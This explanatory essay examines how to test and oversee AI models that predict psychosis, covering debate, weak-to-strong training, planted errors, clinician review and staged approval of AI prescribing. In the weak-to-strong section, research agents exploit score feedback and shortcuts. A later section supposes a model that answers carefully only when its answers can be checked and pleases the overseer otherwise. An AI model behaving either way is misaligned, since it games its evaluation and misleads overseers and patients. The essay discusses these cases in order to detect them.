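| Debate | The record and a debate between two copies of the model, with its preferred answer hidden |

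All clinicians would first judge from the record alone, then give a final yes/no answer and a probability. A final answer that matches the model's prediction would count as accepting it. The record-only group would show how often clinicians would have agreed with the model anyway.

Researchers who record the first judgement can also count how often wrong advice overturns a correct opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7% among pathologists. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. More often, the pathologists stuck to their first assessment whether or not the AI system was right.

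The main results would be how many right predictions the clinicians accepted and how many wrong ones they rejected. Here are some invented results for 100 predictions, of which 75 are right:

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75 |
| Prediction | 72 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 77 |
| Debate | 67 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 77 |

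Debate doubled the number of wrong predictions the overseers rejected, but it also led them to reject five correct ones. Overall accuracy would not show this tradeoff. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a false reassurance may get a patient treated before she becomes psychotic, but a patient whose correct reassurance is rejected may worry needlessly for months. The researchers should therefore report results separately for patients who developed psychosis and those who did not. Separate results would also make it easy to spot a model that predicts no psychosis for anyone.

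Chance limits what any method could achieve. If everyone the model flags has a 60% risk, 40% of its positive predictions will be wrong, and nobody could have identified those from the baseline record. This chance error affects all the groups alike, so the difference between them is more informative than any group's own score. The Brier score of the clinicians' final probabilities adds detail because it improves when a clinician lowers a risk estimate from 60% to 40% and the patient stays well.

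The test would be much smaller than a treatment trial. Suppose clinicians reject 20% of wrong predictions when they see only the prediction and 40% after a debate. By the formula used for randomised trials, detecting that difference takes about 79 judgements of wrong predictions per group. If a quarter of predictions are wrong, each group needs about 316 judgements in total, or 16 clinicians with 20 records each. The real number would be higher, because clinicians who read the same record tend to make the same mistake. The records should also cover many different patients, since a result based on ten of the model's errors might not apply to its other errors.

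Several precautions would keep the outcomes from leaking:

- The model has not seen these patients' outcomes in training and can't search the web.
- The cohort includes everyone who entered by a fixed date, and the records contain no later notes.
- The clinicians have never treated the patients, and the staff who run the sessions don't know the outcomes.
- The clinicians get no feedback until the end, unlike Bowman's participants.
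- Researchers who want to try ten versions of debate choose the best on one set of patients and test it on another.

PRONIA, with its 26 transitions, is too small for this. AMP SCZ should have enough when its two-year outcomes arrive in 2027.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

An overseer can also supply the labels used to train a model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, using a small model to supervise a larger one as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. This can work if the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to show it which task to do. But if the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the strong model may learn them too.

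The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the score of the same model trained on true answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

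In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better training methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning when to trust the weak supervisor and describes its results as "near-lossless".

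The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, a figure calculated from those labels. A real overseer would not have this feedback. The agents also found shortcuts. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could score well without learning anything from the supervisor. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the model knew.

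Some of their tests used harder problems than the training did. For coding, the models trained on easy to medium problems, and part of the test used problems rated from medium-hard to very hard. The agents' best method, developed on the chat task, also worked on coding and maths. Another method worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker there. An overseer therefore couldn't safely assume that a method that works on one subject will work on another.

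Psychosis cohorts would allow a similar test of whether a model trained on short-range outcomes can predict longer-range ones. Researchers could train a model on who becomes psychotic within a year, then test it on which of those still well become psychotic over the next two years. Short forecasting records leave this question open for world events. The test would not show whether the model could predict ten years ahead.

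The gap is harder to interpret for a prognosis, because part of the outcome is chance and nobody knows how large that part is. Suppose a clinician supervises with an AUC of 0.70 and the student reaches 0.80. If perfect prediction were possible, the maximum AUC would be 1 and the student would have recovered a third of the gap. But if the patients were the invented group of 100, and 60%, 20% and 4% were their true risks, even someone who knew those risks exactly would have an AUC of 0.825. The student would then have recovered 0.10/0.125, or 80%, of the gap. A new kind of scan might later divide the 60% group into people at higher and lower risk, which would raise the maximum above 0.825.

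Researchers could instead use the ordinary ceiling, which is the strong model trained on real outcomes. With only 26 transitions, however, that model would be poorly trained. A student that learned from thousands of clinicians' judgements might beat it and so appear to recover more than the whole gap.

### Planted errors

When a prediction turns out wrong, the model may have reasoned badly or the patient may have been unlucky. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by putting a known error into sound reasoning, even before any patient's outcome is known. For example, they could misquote a patient's notes in the model's prognosis, then see whether the psychiatrist notices.

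*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects sound and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, science, coding and other fields, with experts' notes on the flaws. Some errors were planted, and others are real mistakes by models. The tests measure whether a checker can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the flaw.

In the set based on medical exam questions, 160 of 222 solutions were flawed, all because of models' own mistakes. One clinician named the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best AI model did so in 80%. At separating sound solutions from flawed ones, the clinician had an F1 score of 0.55 and the best model 0.94. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are sound with the share of sound solutions that are accepted, and accepting everything would score 0.44. But the human result comes from one clinician, whereas several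 had produced the answer key. On sentences about surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best model.

Naming the error matters because a checker can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. GPT-4o was about as good as some other models at telling which science solutions were flawed, but worse at finding the flaw. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40% of these and the human experts in 26%. A psychiatrist who checks only whether a model's conclusion seems plausible would miss the same kind of error. Recchia and colleagues suggest also using the data in sandwiching experiments where a weak model plays the non-expert and oversees a stronger one.

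An overseer who objects to everything will catch every planted error, so a fair test also needs sound cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) pairs a verified case with versions that each contain an error. In a small pilot, ChatGPT evaluated a student's synthesis of adipic acid, once with correct data and five times with an error added. It caught three of the five errors when simply asked to evaluate the results. It caught all five after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and also when asked to check every line.

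One error changed 2.75 millilitres of an ingredient to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT first accepted the figure, rebuilt the calculation around it and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When it later noticed the mistake, it kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Given the correct data, it always gave the right yield, but when questioned it called the melting point "almost too good". Asking a model to check its work can therefore produce false doubts as well as corrections. The pilot had one run per case, and Lavinda graded the answers knowing which case was which, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of ChatGPT's performance.

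Clinical cases show the same weakness on a larger scale. Lavinda cites a study in which Omar and colleagues added one invented detail to each patient description. Under ordinary conditions, six models repeated or built on the detail in 50% to 83% of their answers. When an oversight method uses a second model as a checker, that model may likewise accept a false statement in the record and reason fluently from it.

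Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers plant errors they can describe and verify, but a model trained to persuade might make mistakes that neither they nor the psychiatrist would think of.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Researchers can run these tests only on questions that someone can already answer, but overseers most need help with questions that nobody can. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to verify because, by definition, people struggle to judge performance on the tasks that require them. It also asks what an overseer should do if a model trained with such a method appears to misbehave, since the model may have gone wrong or may have understood something the overseer missed.

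Success on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones, partly because checkable questions allow methods that the others don't. In Bowman's story task, participants did well by asking the model for a quotation and finding it in the text. A psychiatrist can check a claim about a patient's notes this way, but not a prediction about the patient's next two years.

The problem is worse if the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. A model that answered carefully whenever someone could check, and otherwise gave whatever answer pleased the overseer, would pass every test. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because if training penalises errors only where people can detect them, the model has no reason to be accurate elsewhere. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that training feedback becomes easier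 to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. The clues to whether an answer can be checked may be obvious. Exam questions are recognisable, and a record from 2023 probably has a known outcome by now, while a question about 2040 does not.

For prognosis, the delay helps, because a prediction that nobody can check today can be checked in two years. If the clinic randomly chooses which patients to trace after the model has answered, the model can't be careful only with the patients who will be traced. This works against widespread carelessness but not against rare lapses. Suppose a model gives 2,000 patients a 20% risk, which is correct for all but 100, whose real risk is 50%. Tracing a random 200 would find about 43 transitions where the model predicted 40. Tracing everyone would find about 430 instead of 400, and chance alone could produce an excess that large about one time in twenty.

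Researchers could remove dates and other clues from old records, mix them with records of current patients, and test whether the model can tell which is which. If it does no better than chance, it will have difficulty treating the two groups differently. Researchers could also train a model to be careless only on questions that appear impossible to check, then see whether debate or questioning exposes the carelessness. A method that missed it would deserve little trust. Detecting it would be weaker evidence that the method works, because carelessness that arises in ordinary training might look different.

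A more gradual approach is to repeat the tests with harder questions and stronger models and see whether an oversight method keeps its advantage. Recchia and colleagues recommend this, along with checking that the method beats simply accepting the model's answers. Steady results over several steps would make it more reasonable to trust the method one step further. Failure supports a firmer conclusion, because there is little reason to trust a method on questions without known answers if it fails on questions with them.

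None of these replies helps much with questions whose answers never become known, such as what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

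## Deciding before the outcome is known

A psychiatrist has to decide this week whether to offer therapy to a troubled nineteen-year-old. He has a model's prediction about her and, at best, the model's record on past patients. Whether that record is good enough depends on what he would do with the prediction and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Net benefit

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to combine these considerations in one number. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something simpler than a full decision analysis that would still bear more directly on clinical value than AUC or calibration do. The number is

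net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which one would intervene.

The last term follows from the meaning of the threshold. Suppose the psychiatrist would offer therapy only at a risk of 20% or more. At exactly 20%, he thinks the good and the harm are equal. Of 100 patients with that risk, 20 will become psychotic and 80 will not, so the good done to 20 people balances the harm done to 80. The harm of one needless treatment is therefore a quarter of the good of one useful treatment (0.2/0.8 = 0.25). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to cancer. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

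Koutsouleris and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate net benefit for all 334 PRONIA patients, 26 of whom became psychotic. Clinicians raised 16 correct alarms and 44 false ones. The workflow that combined their answers with a model raised 21 and 41. With a threshold of 20%:

- Clinicians: 16/334 − 44/334 × 0.25 = 0.015
- Workflow: 21/334 − 41/334 × 0.25 = 0.032
- Treating everyone: 26/334 − 308/334 × 0.25 = −0.153

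Treating everyone would be worse than treating nobody, which scores 0. The workflow scores 0.017 higher than the clinicians, which is equivalent to correctly treating 17 more patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

The workflow would have lost almost all of that lead if it had caught five fewer transitions, because its net benefit would have dropped to 0.017, about the same as the clinicians'. The lead may also shrink elsewhere. Koutsouleris and colleagues tested the simpler model in Zurich, where its net benefit was 0.010, compared with 0.031 in PRONIA. Missing one more patient in Zurich would have reduced it to 0.003.

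### The harm of a false alarm

The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Clinicians | Workflow | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.033 | 0.049 | −0.025 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.015 | 0.032 | −0.153 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.040 | −0.019 | −0.537 |

The workflow beats the clinicians at every threshold, because it caught more transitions and raised fewer false alarms. But it beats treating everyone only if the threshold is above about 2%, and it beats treating nobody only if the threshold is below about 34%. (These figures keep the workflow's yes/no flags fixed. A clinic with well-calibrated risks could flag fewer patients when false alarms are costly.)

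The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. An extra appointment every few months does little harm, so a threshold of 10% risk or even less seems reasonable. Antipsychotic drugs can have serious side effects, so someone might reasonably require a 40% risk before prescribing them. The same predictions could therefore justify the appointments but not the drugs.

Needless treatment is hard to count even once the outcome is known. In PRONIA, 53 of the 308 patients who did not become psychotic took antipsychotics. Some may have gained nothing, but others may have had a different reason to take the drugs or stayed well because of them. Stigma and worry are even harder to measure. A student who hears that she may be developing psychosis might leave university, even if the clinic only offers her therapy. Patients will disagree about how bad that is compared with a missed chance of early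 help, so a clinic should ask them rather than just adopt its psychiatrists' threshold.

Net benefit also assumes that treatment helps the people who need it. If the treatment didn't work, even a correct alarm would do no good, so the threshold should be based on evidence from trials of the treatment.

### Letting a clinician overrule the model

The usual safeguard for a partly verified model is to give a clinician the final say. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that "physicians have to be in the loop".

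In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that when an AI system is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who review its work to correct its errors are likely to make the results worse.

This can happen even with conscientious reviewers. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer overrules a share h of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

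(1 − a) × c > a × h

If the model is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors does more good than harm as long as he overrules fewer than 13% of its right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 2%. A reviewer who made last year's answers more accurate could therefore make this year's less accurate, even if he is just as good at reviewing, because the model has improved.

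Emanuel and his co-authors cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people lowered the performance of AI systems that were better than they were. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes more of their evidence, including a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This result is weaker because it shows only that the physicians added nothing. The essay's explanations are algorithm aversion, a distrust of algorithmic advice found in about 75% of studies on the subject, and the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that on real patient cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 scored 76%.

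The argument applies only where the AI system is consistently better, which is the part with the least evidence. Nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated patients. The essay also sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 is out of date too. Newer models may well be further ahead of doctors, but that doesn't make up for the shortage of evidence about real patients. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI.

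In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that many of these studies score steps in a patient's care, such as choosing a test, and that better steps don't always lead to better health. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI system improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The system assisted clinicians, so the trial doesn't show how AI would do alone. The essay does have some evidence from real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But insulin doses give feedback within days, and nobody has comparable evidence for a two-year prognosis.

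### How often reviewers get it wrong

Two recent studies recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI system's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for cancerous and precancerous changes in videos of the oesophagus. The figures for AI alone and for the endoscopists' accuracy come from adding up the published counts.

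| | Chanda and colleagues | Roser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Doctors with AI | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| AI alone | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor stayed wrong | 61 of 171 (36%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor switched to a wrong answer | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

In both studies, the doctors improved with AI advice but would have done better by always following it. They lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. These results don't settle whether doctors in a clinic should always follow the AI or decide case by case. On open-ended questions from new case reports, Chanda's system was right only 62% of the time when it used a model from the same family, and no physicians took that test.

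Supporting evidence can make a reviewer less careful. Chanda's system cited sources for its answers. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the system's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Physicians who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Some may have rated the sources as supportive because the system's answer had already persuaded them, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

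A more detailed display does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often participants followed the AI's advice but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. The advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. They followed good advice or rejected bad advice 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

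Counting how often doctors agree with an incorrect AI diagnosis can exaggerate how much they defer to it, because they make some of the same mistakes without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see an incorrect AI diagnosis gave it as their own in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who could not see the incorrect diagnosis still gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

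In an older experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, radiologists deferred far more. The 27 participants first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, and then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82% to 46%.

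None of these studies involved a long-range prognosis. Van Dee's psychiatrists judged prognoses over only ten weeks, and they couldn't tell when to rely on the model. Experience may not teach doctors to tell. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and rated it as more effective for them, even though they could see that both kinds of patient recovered equally often. A clinic therefore needs to score predictions formally rather than rely on its doctors' impressions.

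### A narrower veto

A reviewer may still be useful for catching rare, gross errors, which barely affect average accuracy. When a change of file format made the kidney model flag every infant, a surgeon who saw the results would have known something was wrong without waiting for any infant's outcome. A psychiatrist would likewise have questioned a formula that gave a typical patient a 96% risk of psychosis.

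A clinic could therefore let reviewers stop a prediction only for a reason that a colleague can check, such as a missing scan or another patient's notes in the file, and not just because they feel the risk is too high. Roser's endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that its advice "did not feel right". The clinic could also occasionally plant a gross error to see whether reviewers still notice, since the mammogram experiment suggests that many won't.

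This narrow veto makes sense only when the model has a clearly better record than its reviewers. Until then, the clinician should keep the final say, and the clinic should record both answers so it can compare them later.

### AI alone, clinician alone or both

Ranji calls for comparisons in real clinics before AI alone replaces clinicians or clinician-AI teams. A trial could assign patients to AI alone, a clinician alone or both together, and measure the patients' outcomes. Which arrangement works best will probably vary by task. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a Stanford-led study in which doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone on complicated questions about managing patients.

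For predictions, an easier comparison is to score the clinicians, the model, and the two combined on the same patients. PRONIA's counts already allow this. At a threshold of 20%, the clinicians' net benefit was 0.015. A model that used clinical data, genetic data and brain scans, but not the clinicians' answers, scored 0.020, with 18 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Adding the clinicians' answers to the model raised its net benefit to 0.031, with 21 correct alarms and 42 false ones.

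The combination did best, but the clinicians had no veto. The algorithm treated their yes or no as another input and determined how much weight to give it. The combination caught only three more transitions, so the improvement could be luck, but it is a reason to test whether psychiatrists contribute more as a source of information than as the final judge.

### Permission in stages

An overseer can also grant a model more freedom as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physicians' oversight in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details:

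| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

To move up a stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

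Small numbers limit what these targets can show. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Agreement with physicians also can't show that the system is better than they are.

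The third stage could miss rare errors for a long time. If the system writes 200 prescriptions a month and 1% contain a serious mistake that a physician would recognise, a sample of 20 would include none of them in about 82% of months. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a related concern that human review in an earlier Utah pilot would become occasional instead of continuous.

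Still, the scheme is reasonable for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that those who don't improve go to a clinician, so the company can see many of its failures during the pilot.

A staged scheme may not measure outcomes until late, even when they come quickly. In Utah's earlier pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. About three months after the pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that a practitioner still had to authorise every request and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in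 April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

If the outcome took two years, as it might for psychosis, the first two stages could still end after 12 weeks. If 500 patients at clinical high risk joined at a steady pace over those 12 weeks, their average follow-up would be six weeks. At the pooled rate of 8% in six months, only about 9 would have become psychotic, out of perhaps 90 who would do so within two years. The scheme could show whether the software ran properly, whether psychiatrists agreed with it and whether patients found its predictions upsetting, but almost nothing about whether the predictions were right. The model could still have reached the stage with the least supervision by then.

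A clinic should therefore introduce a psychosis model in stages, based on the outcomes known so far and how much harm an error could do. It could start with a silent run, which exposes nobody to the model's mistakes. If the data arrive correctly and the model did well on past patients from elsewhere, the clinic could let it add low-risk care, such as extra appointments, but not remove any. The model's predictions should count as a reason to withhold therapy only after enough patients have been followed for two years.

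The overseer should also work out in advance how many people an undetected error could affect:

patients exposed = patients per year × years until the outcome

A group of clinics that sees 300 such patients a year will have acted on about 600 predictions by the time the first patient reaches the two-year mark. Permission should lapse on a fixed date unless the results support it, and a replacement model should start in the silent stage.

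### Monitoring after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. But according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, the FDA declined to comment on Utah's renewal pilot because it considered the matter outside its purview. Monitoring in Utah depends mainly on the state's agreements with the companies. Nolla Health sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed.

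The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report incidents and also to gather and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. The EU's AI Act will place a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems once that part of the law takes effect.

Incident reports work best for failures that people notice. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of psychosis at 5%, her clinic discharges her, and a hospital admits her with psychosis 18 months later. The hospital may never learn about the prediction, and one such case would prove little about the model anyway.

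A clinic can find such errors only by tracing its low-risk patients as well as those it treated. It should log every prediction with the model's version, follow all the patients or a random sample of them, and decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend the model. For instance, it could suspend the model if 11 or more of 100 patients with a stated risk of 5% became psychotic, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the stated risk were correct. The low-risk patients also provide a clearer test of the model than the high-risk group, because the clinic did less to change their outcomes.
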